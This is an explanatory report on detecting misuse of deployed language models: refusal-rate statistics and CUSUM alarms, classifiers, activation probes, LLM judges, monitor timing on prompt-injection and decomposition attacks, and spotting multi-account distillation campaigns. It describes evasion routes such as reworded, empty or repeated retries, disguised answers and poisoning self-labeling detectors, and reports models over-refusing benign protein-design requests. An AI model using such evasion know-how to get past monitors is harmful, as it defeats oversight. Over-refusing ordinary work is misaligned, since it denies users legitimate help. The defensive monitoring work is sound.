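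A specialist's base rate can be higher than 20% even when the requests are benign. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, a third of which concerned human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of these and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. A biologist sending ten such requests would have about a 7% chance of at least six refusals with the older model and about a 94% chance with the newer one. A fixed threshold at that level would then flag nearly everyone in the laboratory. It seems better to compare users with their own history, or with others who do similar work, though a new account has no history and an attacker can claim any profession.

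All these probabilities assume that one refusal doesn't make the next more likely. That assumption often fails within a conversation, where one flagged turn can cause a run of refusals. In the extreme case, every request after the first refusal is also refused, so a user gets six or more refusals whenever the first comes within the first five requests. At a 1% base rate, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, compared with 2 in 10 billion if refusals were independent. An operator can remove much of this error by counting a run of refusals in one conversation as a single event.

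Conversations from the same person also resemble one another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs from two public chat sites to estimate whether a refusal makes users less likely to continue. In the logs of one GPT-4 Turbo version, 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from network addresses with more than one conversation. Allowing for repeat users made the standard error of Kireyev's estimate for GPT-3.5 6.55 times as large, the same increase as discarding about 98% of a set of independent conversations. That estimate is about whether users continue, but refusal rates computed from the same kind of log will have a similar problem, and an operator who ignores it will mistake too many chance fluctuations for real changes.

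### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have long had to decide whether a change in a defect rate is due to chance or a real fault. The usual tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s. It plots a rate over time, with a centre line at the normal level and limits on either side, often three standard deviations away. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate.

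For a product with *n* independent requests a day and a normal refusal rate *m*, the standard deviation of the daily rate is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*). If *m* is 1.059% and the product gets 100,000 requests a day, the upper limit is about 1.16%, so the rise to 1.177% would probably trigger an alarm within a day or two. With 10,000 requests a day, the limit is about 1.37%, and the same rise would take 25 days on average to trigger an alarm.

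The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is quicker with small, lasting changes because it adds up the evidence from one day to the next. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. If *x*ₜ is the refusal rate on day *t*, the sum is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*),

with an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* is subtracted every day so that small fluctuations don't accumulate, and people often set it to half the change they want to detect. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long quiet period from building up credit that would hide a later rise.

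In this invented example for the smaller product, *m* = 1.06%, *k* = 0.06 percentage points and *h* = 0.5 percentage points.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate *x*ₜ (%) | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Sum *S*ₜ | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The refusal rate doesn't come near the control chart's limit of 1.37% on any single day, but the sum passes 0.5 on day 9, which is about the average delay in detecting a rise of this size.

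If requests were independent, these settings would cause a false alarm only once every few years. If the daily rate varies twice as much as independence implies, they would cause about one a month, according to a standard approximation. Kireyev's figures suggest that such excess variation is likely, so an operator should set *h* from the variation in its own past data rather than from the textbook formula.

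Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should monitor deployed models with alarms of this kind and track refusal behaviour, among other things. Xie also stresses the problem of dependence between observations. Because users adapt to earlier answers, it may be more useful to compare today's refusal rate with what the recent past would predict than with a fixed average.

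However well someone tunes it, a CUSUM on the refusal rate can't detect an attack that causes no extra refusals. Suppose there are normally no attacks, so *m* = *f*. During an attack the daily rate averages *f* + *a*(*q* − *f*), and the amount added to the sum each day therefore averages

*a*(*q* − *f*) − *k*.

The sum climbs steadily only if *a*(*q* − *f*) is greater than *k*. With *f* = 1% and the *k* above, if the system refuses 60% of the attackers' requests, those requests must make up more than about 0.1% of all requests for the sum to climb. If it refuses only 5% of them, they must make up more than 1.5%. If *q* = *f*, every request has the same chance of refusal as before the attack, so the sum behaves as it would without one. An alarm may still occur, but no sooner than a false alarm would have. Lowering *h* doesn't help, because it makes alarms more frequent by the same amount with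 or without the attack.

A second sum can track falls in the refusal rate, which would catch some attacks that have begun to succeed. It would not have detected the fall in the example above, from 1.059% to 1.012%, because the difference is smaller than *k*.

The operator also has to choose what counts as normal. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes fixed limits, which are set once from an initial period, from adaptive limits, which move with recent data. Fixed limits suit a stable system. Adaptive limits suit one that drifts naturally, but they miss an attack that increases slowly enough, because its effects become part of the baseline.

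### Other causes of a change

Even when an alarm correctly detects a lasting change, the cause may have nothing to do with attackers.

The refusal rate may change because the model has changed. Chen and colleagues found that the share of opinion survey questions GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1% between March and June 2023. The questions came from ordinary public polls, and in one example the newer version declined, saying it had no personal opinions. A survey product that switched from the March version to the June version would have seen a huge rise in refusals without any change in its users. Of the sensitive questions, GPT-4 answered fewer in June (5%, down from 21%), while GPT-3.5 answered more (8%, up from 2%).

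In a more recent measurement, *RefusalBench* gave three Claude Opus versions the same prompts, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. Twenty-one of the 23 were benign. All three versions refused every prompt in the riskiest group, so Opus 4.7 could not have improved on those.

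Newer versions of a model sometimes refuse less often than older ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found substantially fewer default refusals from updated GPT and Claude models than from their predecessors. An operator therefore has to measure the refusal rate of each new version and can't assume it will rise or fall.

A provider can also change the refusal rate by adjusting a classifier's threshold, without changing the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the classifier's blocks separately from the model's own refusals on a hard subset of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. With Claude Opus 5, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the refusals came from a component that the provider could adjust without changing the model's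 name. The Opus 4.7 refusals may also have come from such a component. Weidener and colleagues attribute them to Anthropic's whole access path rather than specifically to the model's weights, because 99.8% of them gave the same kind of policy reason.

A provider may tighten its threshold because someone attacked the model elsewhere, so a deployer may see refusals rise even when all its own users are innocent. This could have happened when Anthropic added its classifier after the Fable 5 bypass.

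News events can raise the refusal rate by changing what people ask. After a widely reported poisoning, for example, a health assistant would probably get many questions about the poison, and some of them would trigger refusals. Jailbreaks can also spread online, and tianpan.co describes users copying phrases such as "for a research paper" from screenshots and videos. The resulting refusals come from attempts to get around the rules, but a thousand curious people trying a phrase they saw online are a different problem from one determined attacker.

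New users can raise the rate too. In an MIT study cited by tianpan.co, a leading model declined 11% of questions from less educated, non-native English speakers and 3.6% from a comparison group. Refusals might therefore rise when a product launches in a new country, even if the new customers want the same things as the old ones.

Kireyev provides the clearest evidence that a change in traffic alone can change the refusal rate. One GPT-4 Turbo snapshot refused 8.4% of a sample of somewhat risky conversations in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024, with the same snapshot name and sampling settings. Kireyev's analysis accounted for what people asked and how risky it was, and adding the date changed the results very little, which suggests that the prompts had changed. An outside observer would find it hard to rule out an unannounced change in the provider's filters. Either way, fixed limits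 set in November would have produced alarms for much of that winter.

Replaying a fixed set of prompts helps separate these causes. If the refusal rate on the fixed set changes by more than chance, something in the system has changed. If it doesn't, the change in the live refusal rate probably comes from the traffic. The replay has to go through the same filters as customers' requests, or it will miss a change in a filter. Canary releases, which send a small share of traffic to a new version first, allow a similar comparison on live requests.

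| Possible cause | Refusal rate on fixed prompts | What else to look for in the log |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Usually changes | The change starts when a new model name or release first appears |
| New classifier threshold | Usually changes | Classifier refusals change, while refusals written by the model stay level |
| News event | Stays level | Many unconnected users ask about one topic |
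| New users | Stays level | Long-standing users have the same rate as before |
| Failed attacks | Stays level | A few users, or many near-identical prompts, account for the rise |

Several causes can coincide, and an attack that uses many accounts may look like an influx of new users until someone compares the prompts.

### A refusal followed by a reworded retry

Since a single refusal shows so little, it may be more useful to look at what the user does next. tianpan.co's *The Bypass Vocabulary* recommends looking for sessions in which a user gets a refusal, adds a phrase such as "hypothetically" and then gets an answer. The suggested measure covers users who request the same kind of thing again within a set number of seconds of a refusal, and is the share of those second requests that succeed. The post argues that a rising share means users have found a way around the policy, but it offers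 no data.

Tracking how often retries succeed has one clear advantage over tracking the refusal rate. When attackers find a wording that works, the model refuses them less often, but their retries succeed more often. In the earlier example, where *q* drops from 60% to 5%, the share of attackers' requests that succeed rises from 40% to 95%.

The advantage may not last, because the pattern requires a refusal first. If each of an attacker's attempts is refused independently with probability *q*, the chance that one fails and the next succeeds is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 24% when *q* = 60% but less than 5% when *q* = 5%. The number of refusal-and-retry pairs therefore falls once attackers know what to write, and someone who copies a working phrase from the start will produce none, so the measure is best at catching people who are still experimenting.

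To measure how often users retry, Kireyev had a language model classify 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal and 2,000 that they sent after an answer. Excluding empty messages, 58% of those sent after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% escalated to jailbreak tactics, such as asking the model to adopt a persona or threatening it, compared with 6.5% of those sent after an answer.

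The users who keep writing after a refusal are also a selected group. In 7 of the 13 sets of conversations that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. Those who continue are presumably more persistent, and would include both attackers and people who really need the answer.

Some users retry without rewording their request. Among the messages that followed a GPT-3.5 refusal, 41% were empty. An empty message makes the model try again, and in a spot check the new answer often contained what the model had just refused to write. Repeating a request can also work by chance. One request for a cartoon plot appeared word for word in ten GPT-4 Turbo conversations, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, someone who sent the request seven times would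 be more likely than not to get an answer. A monitor that looks only for changed wording would miss these users, so it should also look for identical and empty retries.

When a user honestly clarifies a request after a refusal, the log shows the same pattern as a bypass. For example, someone who adds "for a thriller I'm writing" may or may not be telling the truth. A high retry success rate could therefore mean that the safeguards are easy to evade, or that they produce many false refusals.

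No published study appears to have measured the recall or precision of refusal and retry as an attack signal. Kireyev recorded what users did but didn't establish which of them were attackers. The two chat sites also attracted enthusiasts and testers, and the analysis covered only English conversations that began with a somewhat risky prompt, so the 20% figure is probably too high for a shop's assistant. A proper test would need reviewers to check, for a random sample of retries from live traffic, whether the second answer gave the user something the policy forbids. They would also need to examine some sessions without a refusal to estimate how many attackers succeed at the first attempt.

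## Detecting misuse in a single conversation

The refusal rate can't reveal attacks that the system answered, so a monitor has to read the conversation itself to find them. Four kinds of monitor do this: classifiers that read the prompt, classifiers that read the answer, general language models that act as judges, and probes that read the model's internal activations. All of them treat each conversation separately, so detecting an attack spread over several accounts also requires monitors that compare accounts.

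### What each monitor reads

An input classifier is usually a small language model trained by the provider on examples of allowed and forbidden prompts. It misses harm that becomes visible only in the answer, which an output classifier can catch unless the attacker has had the model disguise the answer. Anthropic used to combine the two to guard against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that attackers got past both with scattered questions and disguised answers. Disguising answers can also make the model less accurate. Two attacks of this type cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Anthropic then switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt and cost about 50% more to run.

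An operator who uses a language model as a judge can change the policy by rewriting the judge's instructions instead of training a new classifier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested three of Google's Gemini models as judges of whether a prompt asked for help with a cyberattack. They warn that a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of each conversation. They also tried eight other versions of the instructions and found no significant improvement, so rewording probably can't fix a judge that performs poorly.

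A probe doesn't read text at all. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at every one of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the text is harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *x* is the list of activations for one token, *w* contains a weight for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training finds the values of *w* and *b* that best separate harmful from harmless examples.

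The model has to compute *x* anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on all layers, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But only the company that runs the model can read its activations, so a deployer that buys access through an API can't use a probe. A probe is also fitted to one model's activations, so a new version of the model may well need a new probe.

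Operators must also decide whether the answer should wait for the probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that offers both options. An inline probe can stop an answer before the next token, while an asynchronous one adds no delay but may raise the alarm after the user has received some of the text. If an inline probe doesn't finish in time, the operator can either let the text through, which attackers might exploit, or block it, in which case a technical fault would cause a refusal.

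| Monitor | What it reads | Extra cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The prompt | A small model, once per prompt | Harm that appears only in the answer |
| Output classifier | The answer, sometimes with the prompt | A small model, throughout the answer | Disguised answers, if it doesn't read the prompt |
| Language model as judge | Any text the operator supplies | Up to the cost of the main model | Attacks that its instructions don't describe well |
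| Activation probe | The model's activations | Very little computation | Text unlike its training data, such as very long prompts |

### How a probe handles long text

A probe scores every token, but the provider needs one decision about the whole text. Averaging the scores, the obvious way to combine them, fails badly on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens that contained a request for help with a cyberattack among ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of these attacks because the many harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones in the average.

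If the provider uses the highest score instead, a harmless prompt of a million tokens has a million chances to cause a false alarm. One probe that worked this way caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers compromised by averaging the scores within windows of ten tokens and using the highest average. This method missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

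During live monitoring, the probe has to score a conversation before it ends, but its training labels usually describe the whole conversation. Suppose two conversations begin identically and only one later turns harmful. If training gives every token equal weight, the probe will learn to score their shared, harmless opening at 50%. Anthropic's training method avoids this by giving the most weight to the tokens the probe scores highest. It also averages the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens, so a single odd word shouldn't trigger an alarm.

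### When attacks are rare

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. That is 1,000 attacks and 9,999,000 harmless conversations. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 900 of the attacks and raises 9,999 false alerts. Its precision is about 8% (900 out of 10,899), so roughly eleven of every twelve flagged conversations are harmless.

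In general, if *a* is the attack share (counted here in conversations), *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = *aR* / (*aR* + (1 − *a*)*F*).

Better recall would hardly raise precision, which would still be only 9% if the monitor caught all 1,000 attacks. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 47%. A tenfold increase in attacks would have the same effect with no change to the monitor, so an operator can't infer from higher precision that the monitor has improved.

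### Adding a second check

The monitor in this example flags only about 0.1% of conversations, so the provider can afford a much more expensive check on those. Suppose the provider uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, with the error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured. The judge missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.3% of ordinary harmless ones. Of the 900 true alerts, 823 would remain, along with 30 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision would rise from 8% to 96%, while overall recall would fall from 90% to 82%, because both the monitor and the judge would have to flag an attack.

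This is too optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach the judge resemble attacks, which is why the first monitor flagged them. The same researchers also tested the judge on harmless cybersecurity questions that look like attacks, and it flagged 14.1% of them. At that rate, 1,409 false alerts would remain and precision would be 37%.

The true figure depends on how often the two monitors make the same mistakes, so it helps to combine monitors that work differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that, on jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a text classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone.

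A provider can also send the second monitor only the cases the first is unsure about. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for their probe. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, prompts that score above the higher one count as attacks, and a language model decides the rest. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. The error measure weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a company with different priorities might choose different thresholds.

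Anthropic's version uses a probe to score every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a text classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. The company tested this on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, recording the system's decisions without acting on them. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The table compares it with Anthropic's earlier designs. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction.

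| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is much more certain than the gain in robustness. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the first system and one in 198,000 attempts on the last. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so luck may explain part of the difference.

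Most refusals could be mistaken even if the refusal rate is only 0.05%. At that rate, the 10 million daily conversations above would produce 5,000 refusals. Only 1,000 of those conversations are attacks, so at most one refusal in five could be correct.

### A probe compared with text monitors

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI tested whether a probe can work without a second check. They built the probe for the company's model Beam. It is more elaborate than a linear probe because it has a small memory that carries information forward from earlier tokens.

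The researchers collected long sessions in which an AI agent used tools, some from real deployments and some from automated attacks. A language model divided each session into chunks of one request, action or explanation, and labeled each chunk harmful or harmless under a cybersecurity policy. The researchers trained the probe on more than a million labeled chunks. They then tested the probe and Kimi K3, an open-weight language model that read the text, on 6,282 other sessions. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

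| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful sessions caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful sessions caught, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the 5% setting, the two monitors were almost equally good at detecting sessions that contained misuse (94.1% and 92.6%). The difference may not matter much to a provider that only wants a list of sessions to review. The probe was better at finding the harmful parts of a session, which is useful to a provider that wants to interrupt a harmful action and let the rest of the session continue.

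The comparison also favours the probe in one respect, because the same labeling process produced its training data and the test answers, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. On a public set of isolated requests, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%, and all three text monitors in the study did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

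The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users. This is much better than 5%, presumably because few of those users were working on anything like an attack. But with this false positive rate and the probe's 94.1% recall, the provider in the earlier example would get about 56,000 false alerts a day and 941 true ones, a precision of less than 2%. So this probe also seems to need a second check.

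Running it also slows the model. With 64 simultaneous users, when it shared the model's processors, it reduced the model's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

The researchers also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Of all attempts, 8.27% succeeded without the probe, and 0.56% would have succeeded unnoticed with it. But the attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so they couldn't adapt to it. Kramár and colleagues concede that their own methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who do adapt.

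### Judging content or judging actions

The results so far concern users who ask for something harmful. In a prompt injection, the user is innocent, so a monitor that looks for bad intentions in the conversation may be checking for the wrong thing. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in October 2026 with 17 monitor configurations and about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, covering both prompt injections and decomposition attacks.

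Two of the monitors read the whole conversation so far but had different instructions. The content monitor judged whether the tasks in the conversation, taken together, had a harmful purpose. The action monitor judged only what the agent was doing at that moment. The study measured how well each monitor separated harmful from harmless transcripts by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

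On decomposition attacks, the content monitor had an AUC of 0.96 and the action monitor had 0.95. On prompt injections, the content monitor had an AUC of only 0.52, while the action monitor had 0.99.

The content monitor probably failed because the harmless injection transcripts also contain a malicious instruction, though the agent refuses to follow it. A monitor that reacts to the instruction will flag both groups. Its alerts could still be useful, since a company may want to know that someone planted an instruction in its email. But they don't show whether the attack worked, which is more urgent to know.

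A related weakness of action monitors is that they often flag transcripts in which the agent refused. The researchers changed copies of the decomposition transcripts so that the agent refuses the harmful step. With most of the underlying models, the monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these copies even when the agent refused at the first harmful step. An operator who counts alerts and refusals separately may therefore count many harmless outcomes twice.

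### Whether the alarm comes at the right time

An alert can't undo the leak if it arrives after an agent has emailed stolen passwords to an attacker, yet most tests of monitors give credit for an alert anywhere in a harmful conversation. Pramod and colleagues give credit only if a monitor's first flag falls inside a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal.

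In one example, an agent drafts a phishing email (one that tricks people into revealing passwords) at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor earns full credit if it first flags the conversation at message 25. A first flag at message 1 is too early, because it would interrupt the agent before anything had gone wrong, and a first flag at message 71 is too late.

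The table gives results for four monitors that all ran on Google's Gemma 4 26B. The fourth used one call to pick out relevant quotations and another to score them.

| Monitor | Decomposition attacks flagged | First flag in the window | Injections flagged | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, judging the action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, judging content | 96% | 17% | Unusable | Unusable |
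| Whole conversation, judging the action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Selected quotations | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

"Unusable" means that the monitor flagged more than 10% of the harmless transcripts at every threshold. Even at the strictest threshold, it flagged 63%.

The best monitor flagged 93% of the decomposition attacks, but it flagged only half of them at the right point. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. A decomposition attack develops gradually, so it's harder to say when preparation becomes harm than it is with an injected task, which usually begins with one clear harmful act. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps. In one case, nothing harmful had happened at all.

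How serious this is depends partly on where the window starts. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points. A language model, not a person, also chose the start of each window, and when a different model labeled 40 of the transcripts, the two chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. On the other hand, the researchers set the thresholds on the same transcripts they used to report the results. With thresholds set on separate data, the shares for decomposition attacks were about 12 points lower on average. It seems safe to conclude that these monitors time their alerts poorly on decomposition attacks, but not to rely on the exact percentages.

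Alfano and colleagues also recorded when their probe first raised an alert. Among 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alert came during the first harmful chunk in 56%, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. The probe missed the other 6%. Unlike the Oxford monitors, it was late more often than early. This difference may come mostly from the scoring, because the Oxford window stays open until the attacker's goal is complete. Some of the probe's late alerts might therefore still have come in time to prevent the worst harm.

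Detailed labels seem to help probes detect when harmful requests occur in a conversation. Alfano and colleagues trained probes of the same design with either a label for each chunk or a single label for each session. In a typical pair, the probe with session labels was slightly better at identifying harmful sessions (0.958 against 0.947, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but much worse at finding harmful requests within them (0.641 against 0.900). A provider that wants to intervene mid-conversation should therefore be wary of choosing a monitor by its score on whole conversations.

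### Detectors that train on their own labels

A monitor that works well today may miss next year's attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted on which ones worked. They used archived vote counts to estimate which jailbreaks people would have chosen each day, so the timeline is partly a simulation. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

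Retraining the detector each week would help, but paying people to label every new prompt would be very expensive. The researchers instead had the detector label the new prompts. Each week they added the newly labeled prompts to its training data, treating every label as correct, and trained a new version. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with the true labels.

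The method works when attacks change slowly. If a new jailbreak differs only slightly from older ones, the current detector will probably label it correctly, and the next version can learn from it. But if the detector labels a new kind of attack as harmless, the next version will learn the same error, which can become entrenched. The study found several conditions in which self-labeling failed. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

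| Initial training data and retraining schedule | Never retrained | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, then weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week, then weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week, then monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week, then every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month, then weekly, with a smaller model | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, then weekly, with most of the model frozen | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

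In four of the six cases, a detector retrained on its own labels did worse than one that was never retrained. Retraining on the true labels worked well every time, so the detector's own labels caused the problem. Retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about also backfired, and the detector caught 97.8%. The researchers ran most of these experiments only once, so differences of half a percentage point may be chance, but the decline with less frequent retraining is consistent.

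Live traffic would probably be harder because attacks are likely to be much rarer there than in this study, where jailbreaks made up about 17% of the prompts. At that rate, with a recall of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the prompts that the detector labeled as jailbreaks would be jailbreaks. In 10 million conversations with 1,000 attacks, the same detector would correctly label 997 as attacks and wrongly label 9,999 harmless ones. About ten in every eleven of the new training examples labeled as attacks would then be wrong, and the next version could learn to flag still more harmless conversations. An operator could reduce the problem by having people check the flagged conversations before adding them to the training data, which is far less work than checking all the traffic. That wouldn't correct the attacks that the detector had wrongly labeled harmless.

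The study also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who did might try to teach it to make mistakes, much as attackers can exploit a model that trains on users' votes.

Self-labeling can't be expected to help with attacks that look entirely new. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on two types of automatically generated jailbreak that didn't appear in their data. It caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one type and 14% of the other.

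For such cases, they built a second system, called active monitoring. It takes prompts that have produced a harmful answer and replaces the harmful question in each with ten others about different kinds of harm. If a test model then gives harmful answers in at least five categories, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak, even if it doesn't look like one. This system caught 51% of the successful attacks of one new type and 79% of those of the other.

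Active monitoring did less well on the main data, where it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, and the ten extra requests make it impractical to run on every prompt. But it doesn't depend on the detector's earlier labels. Once an analyst confirms a jailbreak it found, the operator can add it to the detector's training data with a correct label.

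## Detecting spikes and coordinated activity across accounts

In a campaign, one person or group pursues a single purpose across many conversations or accounts. Each conversation can look harmless on its own, so the operator has to compare conversations. The simplest way is to count requests and see whether more are arriving than usual.

### Spikes and baselines

A spike is a rise above the number of requests an operator expects for that hour, user group and product. Suppose the coding assistant's free users in Europe normally send about 9,000 requests between 11 a.m. and noon on a Tuesday, and about 400 between 3 and 4 a.m. on a Sunday. A count of 1,200 would then be a large spike in the Sunday hour but would suggest an outage in the Tuesday hour.

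Let *N* be the count and λ the expected count. If requests were independent, the standard deviation of *N* would be about √λ. Real traffic is more uneven, so the operator estimates from past data how many times larger the variance really is, calls this factor φ, and calculates

*z* = (*N* − λ)/√(φλ).

With φ = 4, the Sunday count gives *z* = 800/40 = 20, which is far too large to be chance. If the operator looked only at the company's total traffic, with 50,000 requests expected in that hour, the same 800 extra requests would give *z* = 1.8. A value that high occurs by chance nearly once a day in hourly counts.

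Dividing traffic more finely makes spikes easier to see but also produces more false alarms. An operator that tracks 50 user groups across 10 products every hour has 12,000 counts a day, and about 16 of them will be more than three standard deviations above average by chance. A higher threshold would help, as would a cumulative sum like the one used for refusal rates.

Real spikes often have innocent causes too. When a provider launches a model, use rises in nearly every group at once. A news event leads many established users to ask about the same topic in their own words. Batch jobs are harder to tell from attacks. If a shop has a model rewrite 50,000 product descriptions overnight, it sends near-identical prompts on a narrow subject at machine speed, and a distillation attack can look much the same. But the shop has nothing to hide, so it will usually send everything from one account under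 its own name.

A harmless spike can also hide a harmful one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which the Chinese company MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. An operator who attributed all of the new model's early traffic to ordinary curiosity would have missed this.

### Signals beside volume

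Operators can't tell a batch job from an attack by volume alone, so they also look at what the requests have in common. Anthropic noticed that accounts it attributed to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It interpreted this as load balancing, in which software spreads work across many accounts to get more done and avoid detection.

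The US advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) also suggests watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with far more use than expected for their type. Nearly every signal can also have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What the operator would see | Possible innocent explanation |
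|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject matter | A group of accounts that only ever asks for one kind of task | A company that bought access for one job |
| Repeated prompt structure | The same template with small changes | An app's built-in prompt, or one that many people copied from a website |
| Synchronised timing | Accounts that start and stop together | Scheduled jobs that run on the hour |
| Shared payment method | Many accounts on one card | An employer that pays for its staff |
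| Shared network address | Many accounts on one connection | A university or office |
| Immediate heavy use | A new account that reaches its limit on the first day | A customer moving from another provider |

Unrelated accounts often match by chance because there are so many pairs to compare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and any two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some unusual feature. The accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 500,000 pairs would share the feature by chance. If the provider also requires a match on a second feature that is just as rare and independent of the first, the expected number of chance matches falls to 0.5.

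The features are often related. Colleagues may share both a network address and a company card, so finding both adds less evidence than the calculation implies. A shared card combined with the same unusual prompt template is probably more informative, since employees with different jobs would normally ask for different things.

### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

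| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payments, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
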